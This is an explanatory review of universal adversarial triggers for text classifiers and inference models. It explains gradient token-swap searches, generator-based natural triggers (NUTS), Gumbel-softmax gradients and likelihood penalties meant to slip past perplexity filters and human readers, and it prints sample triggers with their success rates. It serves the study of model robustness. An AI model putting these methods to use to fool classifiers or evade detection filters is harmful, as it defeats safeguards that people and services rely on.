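# Natural-looking and gibberish universal triggers, and whether perplexity can detect them

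## What are universal triggers, and why are they often gibberish?

A universal trigger is a short, fixed piece of text that causes a language-processing model to make errors on most inputs that contain it. The attacker finds the text once and can then put it, unchanged, in front of any input. The best-known example comes from Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They attacked a text classifier, a model that gives each text one label from a fixed list. It labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and was right on 86.2% of the positive ones. When the words "zoning tapping fiennes" were added to the front of each sentence, that accuracy fell to 29.1%.

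The idea of universal triggers came to language from image recognition. In *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) trace it to a 2017 finding that a single pattern of noise can fool an image classifier on most natural pictures. Image attackers limit the strength of the noise so that the altered picture still looks normal to a person. Text has no obvious equivalent of that limit, because a word is either in the text or not. Wallace and colleagues only limited the length of their triggers and barred a list of words.

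### Universal attacks and attacks made for one input

Most earlier attacks on text worked on one input at a time. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that sorts news stories by topic. In a sentence about the hundredth birthday of the Soweto township, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved the classifier from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. To fool the classifier on another story, the attacker has to search for a new change, which requires access to the model.

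Once an attacker has a universal trigger, nobody needs any access to the model to use it, and the attacker can share it with people who know nothing about machine learning. The trigger may also work on models that weren't used to find it. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using two models for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither), then tested them on a third. Putting the single word "nobody" before the second sentence cut the third model's accuracy from 90.88% to 0.50% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first.

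An attack on one input changes a letter or a word in a sentence that somebody wrote, so most of the sentence's fluency survives. Ebrahimi and colleagues could even require a replacement word to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech as the original, though under those rules they managed only 41 successful examples, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had got right. A universal attacker has the disadvantage of having no sentence to edit. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) points out that methods that replace words in the input do not apply, since the attack has to work on inputs that the attacker has never seen. The trigger is new text, so any fluency it has must come from the method that produced it.

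### The objective

A token is the unit of text a model processes, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a single character, depending on the model. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token in the model. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on an input. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so it grows as that probability shrinks. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how much the loss would rise or fall if any number in an embedding changed slightly. An ordinary user sees only the returned label and cannot compute these gradients.

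Write $F$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input with correct label $y$, and $[t;x]$ for the trigger $t$ followed by $x$. The attacker looks for

$$t^{*}=\arg\max_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(F([t;x]),\,y)\big],$$

that is, the trigger with the highest average loss over many inputs. The average is what makes the attack universal. With a single $x$ in place of the average, the same formula describes an attack made for one input.

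Wallace and colleagues used a slightly different version, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and minimizes the loss for that label. When there are only two labels, both versions push each input in the same direction, because the two labels' probabilities sum to one. Both versions optimize the loss instead of the number of errors, because the number of errors changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

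A trigger can work about as well on new inputs as on the sample used in the average, rather than just fitting the quirks of that sample. When Song and colleagues reran the Wallace attack on a similar film-review classifier, a three-word trigger left accuracy on positive sentences at 20.27% on the data used in the search and 18.92% on fresh test data.

### The search

Trying every trigger is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion three-word sequences. An attacker also can't optimize the trigger directly by following gradients, as they could with the pixels of an image, because a small step away from the embedding of "the" leads to a point that corresponds to no word.

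Wallace and colleagues got around this by adapting the token swap from *HotFlip*. The search starts from a dummy trigger, "the the the", and attaches it to a batch of inputs. One pass backward through the classifier gives the average gradient of the loss at each trigger position. If the token at position $i$ has embedding $e_i$, the effect of putting word $w$ there instead is roughly

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx(e_w-e_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}.$$

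This estimate takes one dot product per word, so it can be computed quickly for the whole vocabulary. But it is a linear approximation of a nonlinear function, and replacing a word is a large enough change that the estimate can be inaccurate. The search therefore takes the 20 words with the best estimates, runs the classifier with each of them in place, keeps the one that does best, and moves on to the next position. It repeats the whole round on new batches until the trigger stops changing. Testing 20 candidates instead of trusting the top estimate improved the results greatly. Keeping several partial triggers at once (beam search) made little difference for classifiers.

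### Why the result is gibberish

The objective contains only the classifier's loss, so it doesn't reward grammar or penalize a trigger for repeating a word or combining three words that have never appeared together. Since nearly all of the eight trillion possible sequences are nonsense, a search that ranks them by loss alone would find a readable phrase only by luck.

The resulting triggers show this. Wallace and colleagues also searched for a trigger that makes negative reviews look positive and got "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Against a model that builds its words from characters, they let the search choose any four characters and got "u^{b", which cut accuracy on positive sentences from 89.1% to 51.5%. When Song and colleagues reran the attack, they got "drown soggy timeout" and a five-word trigger, "drown soggy mixes soggy timeout", which left the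 classifier right on 10.67% of positive sentences.

The strangeness probably comes partly from the list of barred words. Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express an opinion, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would be a trivial way to fool the classifier, and this left only odder words to choose from. But Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, ran the same search and got opinion words, apparently because they had no such list, and the result was still not English: "sucks lifeless lifeless". It cut accuracy on positive sentences from 91.0% to 8.6%, while the hand-picked trigger "bad bad bad", no less negative in meaning, cut it only to 37.8%. The search selected the words to which this particular classifier reacted most strongly, and it did not penalize repetition.

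Universal triggers often contain rare words. Song and colleagues found that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occur 14 times on average in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the film-review collection used in all of these sentiment experiments, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary inputs. This gap somewhat overstates how odd the trigger is. Words like "the" must raise the second average a great deal, and a plain phrase of three nouns would also fall far below it. A plausible explanation for the rare words is that a classifier learns only from the text in its training data. A word that occurs a handful of times may have become strongly associated with one label by accident, with few training sentences to correct the association. The same goes for combinations of words that never appear in the training data.

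Still, not all universal triggers are gibberish. "Nobody" is an ordinary word, and it works as a trigger because the people who wrote the training sentences for the inference task often used it in contradictions. Of all the words in the dataset, it had the strongest statistical association with that label. When one common word is that strongly associated with a label, the search finds it. Triggers of several tokens tend to be gibberish because the search objective doesn't require the words to fit together.

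### Putting a number on gibberish

Word frequency is a crude measure of how strange a text is, because it ignores word order. A language model provides a better measure. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that appear in a text gives the probability of the whole text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) compares an everyday sentence with a shuffled copy, which contains the same words but is far less probable.

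The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability in context,

$$s(w_i)=-\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

A token that was certain to come has surprisal zero, and the value grows without limit as the token becomes less likely. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over the $N$ tokens of a text, which is the same thing as the inverse of the text's probability with the $N$th root taken:

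$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(w_i)\Big)=P(w_1,\dots,w_N)^{-1/N}.$$

The root makes texts of different lengths comparable. Without it, every long text would look strange, because each additional token makes the product smaller.

Here is the calculation for two four-token phrases, using invented probabilities of realistic size. The gibberish phrase is the Wallace trigger, assuming the language model splits the rare surname into two tokens.

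| Fluent token | Probability | Surprisal | Gibberish token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 2.30 | zoning | 0.00001 | 11.51 |
| film | 0.05 | 3.00 | tapping | 0.00001 | 11.51 |
| was | 0.2 | 1.61 | fi | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| good | 0.1 | 2.30 | ennes | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The fluent phrase has probability 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0001, an average surprisal of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10. The gibberish phrase has probability $10^{-16}$, an average surprisal of 9.21 and a perplexity of 10,000. A perplexity of 10 means that the language model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexities in the thousands are not unusual for triggers. Arockiaraj and colleagues scored candidate triggers with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and found perplexities of up to about 100,000.

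Perplexity depends on both the text and the language model that scores it. Jurafsky and Martin report the perplexity of the same set of *Wall Street Journal* articles under three simple models. It is 962 under a model that looks only at how common each word is, 170 under one that also uses the preceding word, and 109 under one that uses the two preceding words. So saying that a trigger has a perplexity of 300 means little unless we know which model scored it.

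There is one more quantity to define. Next-token entropy is the surprisal that a language model expects before it sees the next token: the surprisal of every possible continuation, weighted by its probability,

$$H_i=-\sum_{w}p(w\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\,\ln p(w\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

Entropy and surprisal are both common in research on reading. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) uses them to separate what readers anticipate (entropy) from how they respond to the word that actually comes (surprisal). The two can differ a lot. Suppose a token has probability 0.01, and so a surprisal of 4.61. If it was one of a hundred equally likely continuations, the entropy is also 4.61, and the token is exactly as surprising as expected. If instead it was one of three continuations with probability 0.01 each, and a fourth had probability 0.97, the entropy is only 0.17,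 and the token is far more surprising than expected. Perplexity is computed only from the average surprisal, so it doesn't distinguish these two cases.

### Why an attacker may want fluency

Gibberish is a disadvantage to the attacker only if a person reads the input or a program checks it, but often a person does read it. For example, Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker who adds a sentence to a fake news article so that a classifier labels it legitimate, and such an article is useless unless people read it. Song and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 225 pieces of text from the Wallace attack and 225 unaltered pieces, with five workers judging each piece. The workers called the attack text natural 22.84% of the time and the unaltered text natural 83.11% of the time. Wallace and colleagues had ended their paper by calling for grammatical triggers, partly to make attacks harder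 to notice, and Song and colleagues responded by searching for such triggers among the outputs of a text generator.

The other reason is that a filter may score the input before the classifier gets it. The two phrases in the table have perplexities as far apart as 10 and 10,000, so even a rough threshold will separate them. Passing such a filter is related to passing a human reader, but not the same. A person will accept an unusual surname that a language model scores as very improbable, but may still find a phrase made of common words in a common order out of place at the start of a film review.

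## How can a text generator produce natural-looking triggers?

Arockiaraj and colleagues blame the nonsense in longer triggers on the Wallace search, which updates each word separately. An attacker can avoid this problem by searching only among the outputs of a model that already produces phrases. Song and colleagues did this with Natural Universal Trigger Search (NUTS). The attacker controls the words only indirectly, by adjusting a list of numbers that a text generator turns into a phrase. They repeat the adjustments to make the phrase more misleading to the classifier.

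Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had already searched a generator this way, but for one input at a time. They converted a sentence into its list of numbers, tried random lists close by, and turned each of these back into a sentence until the classifier's label changed. In one example, the first sentence described a man grilling, and the search changed the second from "The man is walking his dog" to "The person is walking a dog". This switched an inference classifier's label from contradiction to entailment. In a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs, people judged 86% of the altered sentences grammatical when the target was a weaker classifier and 78% when it was a stronger one. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, but random sampling makes it slow. A universal attacker has no sentence to convert, so Song and colleagues start from random numbers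 and improve them with gradients.

### The generator

Both attacks use a generator designed by Zhao, Kim and colleagues in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (2017). An autoencoder has two networks, an encoder that compresses a sentence into a fixed-length vector called the code, and a decoder that rebuilds the sentence from the code. The decoder works on codes that come from real sentences, but a vector picked at random may not correspond to any sentence, so an attacker who changed the code freely would soon get nonsense.

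Zhao, Kim and colleagues therefore added a network $G$ that turns random noise into codes. The noise is a vector $n$ whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. A further network, the critic, learns to give different scores to codes from real sentences and codes from $G$. The whole system minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\alpha\,W(P_{\text{enc}},P_{G}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ measures how badly the decoder rebuilds sentences, $\alpha$ is a weight, and $W$ is the distance between the two sets of codes, as estimated by the critic. Each round of training first improves the reconstruction, then the critic, and then changes both the encoder and $G$ so that the critic can separate their codes less well. Once the two sets of codes overlap, an attacker can draw fresh noise, pass it through $G$ and the decoder, and get something like a sentence.

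Neighbouring noise vectors also tend to give similar sentences. When Zhao, Kim and colleagues moved in small steps from one vector to another, the output went from "A man is on a ship path with the woman" to "A man is passing on a bridge with the girl", and then "the girl" became "the dogs". A gradient search depends on small steps like these changing the output only a little.

The generated sentences are often odd, such as "Monks are running in court" and "The man got stolen with young dinner bag". Under a language model trained on real text, the samples had a perplexity of 44.3, compared with 18.8 for samples from an ordinary language model of the same size and 87.8 for samples from an autoencoder without the critic. These figures are for a generator trained on sentences from the Stanford Natural Language Inference collection (SNLI), most of them short descriptions of everyday scenes. Song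 and colleagues used a generator trained on the One Billion Word corpus, a collection of news text.

### Getting a gradient through discrete words

The trigger is $t=D(G(n))$, where $D$ is the decoder. The attacker wants the $n$ whose trigger gives the highest average loss, and so needs the gradient of the loss with respect to $n$. Computing it means working backward from the loss through the classifier, the trigger, the decoder and $G$. The decoder makes this difficult because, at each position, it gives every word in the vocabulary a probability and then picks one word. A tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the chosen word the same, but occasionally switches it to another. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switches.

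Song and colleagues got past this with a technique similar to one from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Suppose the decoder gives word $i$ the probability $\pi_i$. Add to each $\log\pi_i$ a random number $g_i$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. Picking the word with the largest sum is then exactly equivalent to drawing a word according to the probabilities. Jang and colleagues replaced "the largest" with a smooth formula that gives each word a share:

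$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the shares are spread. If three words have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.2, 1.3 and 0.5, the sums are −0.31, 0.10 and −1.80, so the second word has the largest. At $\tau=1$ the shares are 0.37, 0.55 and 0.08. At $\tau=0.1$ they are 0.02, 0.98 and almost 0, which is nearly a definite choice, but the shares still change smoothly with the probabilities.

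In the "straight-through" version, the classifier reads the winning word, and the smooth shares are used only to compute the gradient. This fits Song and colleagues' description, in which the trigger always consists of whole words. But the gradient belongs to a slightly different function from the one being optimized. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a lower temperature reduces this systematic error but makes the gradient vary more from one random draw to the next. An attacker can tolerate a rough gradient because it only guides the search, and the trigger is ultimately judged by how often the classifier errs on the finished phrase.

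### Why the search stays near its starting point

From a random starting vector $n_0$, the attacker repeats the update

$$n_{k+1}=\Pi_{B_\epsilon(n_0)}\big[\,n_k+\eta\,\nabla_{n_k}\mathcal{L}(F([t;x]),y)\,\big],\qquad B_\epsilon(n_0)=\{n:\lVert n-n_0\rVert_2\le\epsilon\}.$$

The expression inside the brackets takes a step of size $\eta$ times the gradient, in the direction that raises the classifier's loss on a batch of inputs. The projection $\Pi$ changes nothing if the step ends within distance $\epsilon$ of the starting vector $n_0$. Otherwise, it moves the vector straight back toward $n_0$ until the distance is exactly $\epsilon$. Song and colleagues took 1,000 steps with $\eta=1000$ and $\epsilon=10$.

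The limit matters because $G$ and the decoder have only been trained on typical noise. Without it, the search would follow the gradient to vectors unlike any in training, and the decoder's output could again be gibberish. Every word of the phrase may change, as long as the noise stays in a region where the generator still produces phrases. This differs from image attacks, where the limit keeps the altered image close to the original.

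The limit is fairly loose, though. The noise in the SNLI text model of Zhao, Kim and colleagues has 100 entries. A random vector of that size nearly always has a length close to 10, because its squared length averages 100. If the generator in NUTS has noise of the same size, a search that moves 10 units straight outward ends at a length of 20, which random drawing would practically never produce. So the formula alone doesn't guarantee fluency. Song and colleagues found a workable value by trying $\epsilon$ at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 and looking at the triggers. When the limit was too small, the search had too few phrases to choose from and the attack was weak, but when it was too large, the phrases became unnatural.

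### Choosing one of 256 candidates

The outcome depends on the starting vector, so Song and colleagues ran the search from 256 random starts and ranked the resulting triggers by

$$m_1+0.05\,m_2,$$

with the lowest score winning. Here $m_1$ is the classifier's accuracy with the trigger in place, as a fraction, and $m_2$ is the trigger's average surprisal per token under GPT-2, which the authors call the GPT-2 loss. The weight of 0.05 means that a trigger may leave the classifier five percentage points more accurate and still win, if its average surprisal is more than one unit lower.

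This last step accounts for much of the fluency. For eight-word triggers against positive film reviews, picking by accuracy alone would have left the classifier right 26.84% of the time, with a GPT-2 loss of 8.80. The ranking gave 26.95% and a loss of 6.85. Against negative reviews, accuracy went from 7.68% to 8.55% and the loss from 8.88 to 6.65. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, the ranking cut perplexity from about 6,600 to 940 for the positive-review triggers and from about 7,200 to 770 for the negative-review ones, while classifier accuracy rose by less than one percentage point in each case.

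The winning trigger could combine low classifier accuracy with low GPT-2 loss because the candidates varied a lot on both. Against negative reviews, the candidates left the classifier with an average accuracy of 23%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and had an average GPT-2 loss of 7.93, with a standard deviation of 0.85. The winner was about one and a half standard deviations better than average on both. Across the 256 candidates, the correlation between accuracy and GPT-2 loss was only −0.08, from which Song and colleagues conclude that naturalness and attack success don't inherently trade off. That conclusion is too strong, because all 256 candidates came from the same generator under the same distance limit, so the correlation doesn't measure what the attacker gave up by using a generator. Measuring that requires a comparison with an unconstrained search.

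### Results on two classifiers

For this comparison, Song and colleagues reran the Wallace attack on the same two classifiers. The first, with 8.7 million parameters, classified the sentiment of film reviews using an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text one word at a time. The second was ESIM, a pretrained inference classifier with 14.5 million parameters, for which the trigger was placed before the second sentence of each pair. Both attacks could use only words in the vocabularies of both the classifier and the generator, and for sentiment they also had to avoid a list of opinion words. The searches used development data, and the accuracies below are for separate test data. On a single graphics processor, finding a trigger took about 2 minutes for the sentiment classifier and 27 for ESIM.

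The table shows the classifiers' accuracy with eight-word triggers. The random-phrase column is a control, for which Song and colleagues drew 256 phrases from the generator without gradient search and kept the most damaging one.

| Inputs | No trigger | Best random phrase | NUTS | Wallace attack | NUTS trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.00% | 43.23% | 26.95% | 15.51% | the accident forced the empty windows shut down |
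| Negative reviews | 82.57% | 39.69% | 8.55% | 2.85% | will deliver a deeply affected children from parents |
| Entailment pairs | 89.76% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | some black women taking the photo last month |
| Neutral pairs | 86.52% | 8.01% | 3.26% | 0.00% | the man drowned in hospital and died in |
| Contradiction pairs | 79.83% | 42.79% | 26.78% | 23.02% | they are helping for training achievement for a |

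The Wallace attack found triggers like "collapses soggy timeout energy energy freshness intellect genitals" for positive reviews. It reduced accuracy more than NUTS did on every class except entailment, where both reduced it to zero. But the NUTS triggers are also universal, and one fixed phrase made a classifier with 82.57% accuracy misclassify more than 90% of negative reviews.

On negative reviews, the gradient search lowered accuracy to 8.55%, compared with 39.69% for the best random phrase in the control. On entailment pairs it didn't help, because the best of 256 random phrases already left ESIM at 0.03%. Some of these entailment failures also may not be errors, since the first sentence rarely supports a claim about women taking a photo, and "entailment" may no longer be the correct label. The sentiment and contradiction results are therefore better evidence for the method than the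 entailment results.

Song and colleagues describe their attack as slightly less successful than the baseline Wallace attack. That is fair for most of the eight-word triggers, but the gap is much larger for some shorter ones. With three words, NUTS found "but neither the", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 43.01%, while the Wallace attack reduced it to 18.92%. With five words, accuracy on contradiction pairs was 40.07% under NUTS and 13.44% under the Wallace attack. Longer triggers don't always do more damage. Against positive reviews, both attacks did slightly worse with eight words than with five, so neither search can be finding the best possible trigger.

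### Transfer to other models and data

NUTS needs white-box access during the search, so an attacker without it has to find triggers on their own model and rely on them transferring to the target. To test transfer, Song and colleagues trained a second sentiment classifier on the same reviews, based on BERT, a larger pretrained language model. It correctly classified 92.86% of positive and 91.15% of negative reviews. They also trained an LSTM classifier on IMDB, a collection of much longer film reviews, and it correctly classified about 90% of each class. The table shows how much accuracy fell when they found a trigger on one model and used it on another.

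| Searched on | Used on | Fall on positive reviews | Fall on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | BERT | 13.91% | 51.19% |
| BERT | LSTM | 41.26% | 25.33% |
| Treebank LSTM | IMDB LSTM | 28.85% | 18.13% |
| IMDB LSTM | Treebank LSTM | 33.67% | 30.05% |

If these are percentage points, BERT still classified about 79% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones correctly when given the triggers found on the LSTM. So some triggers transfer well and others lose most of their effect, and an attacker who can't query the target can't tell in advance which kind they have. The test doesn't include transferred gibberish triggers, so it doesn't show whether fluency makes transfer easier or harder.

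### How natural are the triggers?

Song and colleagues checked naturalness with three automatic measures before they asked people. On average word frequency, the NUTS triggers were closer to ordinary inputs than the Wallace triggers were, for both tasks. The same was true of GPT-2 loss on the sentiment task. On the inference task, the NUTS triggers had a lower loss than even the sentences that people had written. The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence, because GPT-2 had also helped to choose the winning triggers. Song and colleagues also gave the Wallace attack 256 random starts and the same ranking, but neither its success nor its naturalness changed, so the number of attempts alone doesn't explain the NUTS triggers' advantage.

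The third measure was the number of errors per word that two online grammar checkers, Scribens and Chegg Writing, found in the triggers.

| Task | Checker | NUTS | Wallace attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Scribens | 12.50% | 15.63% |
| Sentiment | Chegg Writing | 21.88% | 28.13% |
| Inference | Scribens | 2.08% | 4.17% |
| Inference | Chegg Writing | 8.33% | 20.83% |

NUTS scores better in every comparison, but the counts behind these percentages appear to be tiny. One trigger each of three, five and eight words for both sentiment labels makes 32 words in total, and every sentiment percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of errors out of 32. If so, Scribens found four errors in the NUTS triggers and five in the others. The three inference labels make 48 words, and the largest gap in the table is there, with four errors against ten. The checkers also passed most of the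 gibberish, so they wouldn't be much use as a defense.

The human study is more informative. Song and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them two kinds of question. In the first, workers saw a NUTS trigger beside a Wallace trigger and picked the more natural one, or answered "not sure". Each of the 450 pairs received five judgments. When the triggers stood alone, 77.78% of the judgments favoured NUTS and 10.93% favoured the Wallace trigger. When each trigger stood in front of an ordinary input, as it would in an attack, the figures were 61.16% and 21.69%. The preference probably shrinks because most of the text that workers compare is then ordinary writing.

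The second question asked workers whether a single text was natural, so they were looking for something wrong. They called 44.27% of the texts with NUTS triggers natural and 50.49% unnatural. For comparison, they called 22.84% of the texts with Wallace triggers and 83.11% of the unaltered texts natural. By this measure, the generator closed about a third of the gap between gibberish and real writing.

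The exact figures may be unreliable. Workers earned one cent per task and called 14.40% of the unaltered texts unnatural, so some may have answered carelessly. Careless answers shrink the differences between the percentages, so the true gaps may be wider. The study also used only triggers of three, five and eight words. If it used only the one trigger that Song and colleagues print for each length and label, the 225 attacked texts contained just 15 different triggers. However, the workers had been told to judge naturalness, and someone reading a review to learn about a film may well notice less.

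### What the generator limits

NUTS can find only triggers that its generator can write, using words the classifier also knows, so it would miss a very effective fluent phrase outside that range. The triggers it does find share the generator's faults. "A flat explosion empty over", the five-word trigger for positive reviews, is hardly more grammatical than a random list of words, though it left the classifier with 25.85% accuracy. Zhao, Dua and Singh had warned that the quality of their examples depended directly on the generator. Zhao, Kim and colleagues, who designed the generator, had tested it only on short sentences and found it quite sensitive to its training settings.

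The target models are also old. LSTM classifiers, ESIM and BERT all date from 2018 or earlier, and even BERT is much smaller than a current chat model. The experiments show that fluent universal triggers existed for small classifiers of that period, but not how often they exist for newer models, which have learned from far more text and may have fewer accidental associations between a phrase and a label.

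GPT-2, which Song and colleagues used only for ranking, already wrote much better English than their autoencoder, but it could not simply replace the autoencoder as the generator. An ordinary language model produces text one token at a time and has no noise vector, the short list of numbers that an attacker can adjust slightly to turn one sentence into a similar one. Zhao, Kim and colleagues made the same point in defense of their design. They argued that a language model may estimate the probability of text better, but that moving smoothly between its sentences would take a combinatorial search. An attacker who wants to use the better model to score text for fluency therefore has to go back to searching over tokens and add the model's score to the objective, as Arockiaraj and colleagues did.

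## How can language-model likelihood be built into the search?

A search over tokens can use a language model's probabilities in four ways. The attacker can add the trigger's log probability to the objective, so that fluency counts at every step. They can use the probabilities to limit which replacement tokens the search may try. They can use fluency only after the search, to rank the finished candidates, as Song and colleagues did with the 256 triggers from NUTS. Or they can write the trigger from left to right, choosing each word for both fluency and attack strength. Most of the attacks below combine two or more of these methods.

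### Weighing attack strength against probability

Any of these methods needs a rule for comparing a strong but odd trigger with a weaker but more natural one. The simplest rule is a weighted sum,

$$\text{score}(t)=A(t)+\lambda\,\log P(t).$$

Here $A(t)$ is the attack gain, or how much the trigger raises the classifier's average loss. The term $\log P(t)$ is the negative of the trigger's total surprisal under a language model, so it is never above zero. The weight $\lambda$ is the amount of gain the attacker will give up for one more unit of log probability.

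Take three candidates with invented values:

| Candidate | Gain | Log probability | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −12 | **2.0** | −0.4 | −4.0 |
| B | 1.2 | −4 | 1.2 | **0.4** | −0.8 |
| C | 0.3 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | **−0.2** |

With λ = 0, the search ignores fluency and selects A, as the original Wallace search would. λ = 0.2 selects B, and λ = 0.5 selects C, which is very fluent but barely affects the classifier. The choice switches from A to B at λ = 0.1, because B has 0.8 less gain but 8 more units of log probability, and from B to C at λ = 0.3. An attacker rarely knows these values in advance and so usually has to try several weights.

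A weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises. Suppose a fourth candidate has a gain of 0.6 and a log probability of −3. It is more fluent than B and stronger than C, but no value of λ selects it, because B scores higher whenever λ is below 0.6 and C scores higher whenever λ is above 0.15. An attacker who looked for the strongest trigger with a log probability of at least −3.5 would choose it. So when the attacker knows a perplexity filter's threshold, a hard limit may work better than a weight.

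*Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (2022) applies the weighted sum directly to universal triggers that make a conversational model produce toxic replies. One of its attacks adds the log probability of the trigger's tokens to the objective of Wallace and colleagues. The added term has no adjustable weight, and its probabilities come from the model under attack.

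An attacker can add other terms in the same way, though each one makes the search harder. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes universal triggers against a fact-checking model, found using an extra term that rewards keeping the original claim's meaning. The term preserved meaning better, but made it harder to find triggers that were very effective against the model and left the claim's correct label unchanged.

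### A fluency penalty with a gradient

The log probability of a text is defined for whole tokens, so it has no gradient that a search could follow. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, solved this by extending the definition to mixtures of tokens. For each position in the text, their attack stores a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The Gumbel-softmax formula turns these into shares, and the classifier receives an average of the token embeddings, weighted by the shares. The language model receives the same averages. If $\tilde\pi_i(w)$ is the share of token $w$ at position $i$, the penalty for that position is

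$$-\sum_{w}\tilde\pi_i(w)\,\log p(w\mid\tilde\pi_1,\dots,\tilde\pi_{i-1}),$$

which is the average surprisal of the tokens in the mixture. For example, suppose that a position is 70% "consumers", with a surprisal of 6, and 30% "computers", with a surprisal of 1. The penalty is 4.5. If the search moves ten percentage points from "consumers" to "computers", it falls to 4.0. Small changes in the shares therefore produce small changes in the penalty, which is what a gradient search needs. Once a single token has the whole share, the penalty equals that token's ordinary surprisal.

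The full objective, which the search minimizes, is

$$\text{margin loss}+\lambda_{\text{lm}}\cdot\text{fluency penalty}+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\cdot\text{change in meaning}.$$

The margin loss measures how far the classifier is from scoring the best wrong label above the correct one by a chosen margin, and it is zero once that margin is reached. After that, only the other two terms have a gradient, so the search can use its remaining steps to make the text more natural. The last term compares the altered text with the original, using embeddings that depend on each token's context. After 100 steps, Guo and colleagues sampled up to 100 texts from the stored probabilities and stopped at the first one the classifier got wrong.

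They attacked classifiers based on three pretrained language models, GPT-2, XLM and BERT. The tasks were sorting encyclopedia articles and news stories by topic, judging the sentiment of Yelp and IMDB reviews, and natural language inference. On 1,000 test inputs per task, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.5–99.2% to 2.5–10.2%. Across all three models, accuracy after the attack was at most 13.5%.

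Each of these texts is an altered copy of one human-written text. The search takes about 20 seconds, and every new text requires a new search, so the results don't show that a universal trigger could be equally strong and fluent.

The evidence for the fluency penalty is a few printed examples. In a news story about Turkey's talks with the European Union, the attack with the penalty changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" and described Turkey as negotiating with Barcelona. Without the penalty, the story contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". Both versions changed the classifier's label from "World" to "Business". The penalty appears to steer the search toward whole words in grammatical places, even if the result makes little sense. But Guo and colleagues don't report perplexities with and without it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

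The method would also be harder to use for a universal attack. Guo and colleagues set the initial stored probabilities to strongly favour the original tokens, and the similarity term discouraged big changes, so most of the original sentence survived. A replacement word therefore usually had human-written words around it, whereas a universal trigger starts without any such neighbours.

The language model must also have the same vocabulary as the classifier, because both take the same mixtures as input. For BERT, Guo and colleagues had to train a new language model with BERT's vocabulary. An optimized sequence of tokens may also change when it is converted to text and tokenized again. One attack produced "jui" followed by "cy", which the tokenizer then split as "juic" and "y". Such changes affected about 2% of tokens and weakened the attack only slightly.

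### Low perplexity without readable text

Adding likelihood to the objective doesn't guarantee readable text, and an attacker may not even want it. The clearest demonstration comes from Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*. (This is a different Song from the one who developed NUTS.) A semantic collision is a text that has nothing to do with a given input but that a model scores as similar to it. For example, a website that merges duplicate questions might merge a real question with an advertisement. The attacker knows the model's internals and maximizes

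$$(1-\beta)\,S(x,c)+\beta\,\log P(c),$$

where $S(x,c)$ is the model's similarity score for the input $x$ and the collision $c$. Dividing by $1-\beta$ gives the weighted sum from above with $\lambda=\beta/(1-\beta)$, so $\beta=1/3$ corresponds to $\lambda=0.5$.

Song, Rush and Shmatikov began with an "aggressive" search that ignores fluency. It optimizes a mixture of words at every position, converts the mixtures to whole words from left to right, and repeats both steps until the similarity score stops rising. Their "regularized" version adds a differentiable likelihood term, much like the one Guo and colleagues used a year later. It also restricts part of the text, such as the second half, to the most frequent English words. This exploits a known weakness of language models, which give high probability to endless repetition of common words.

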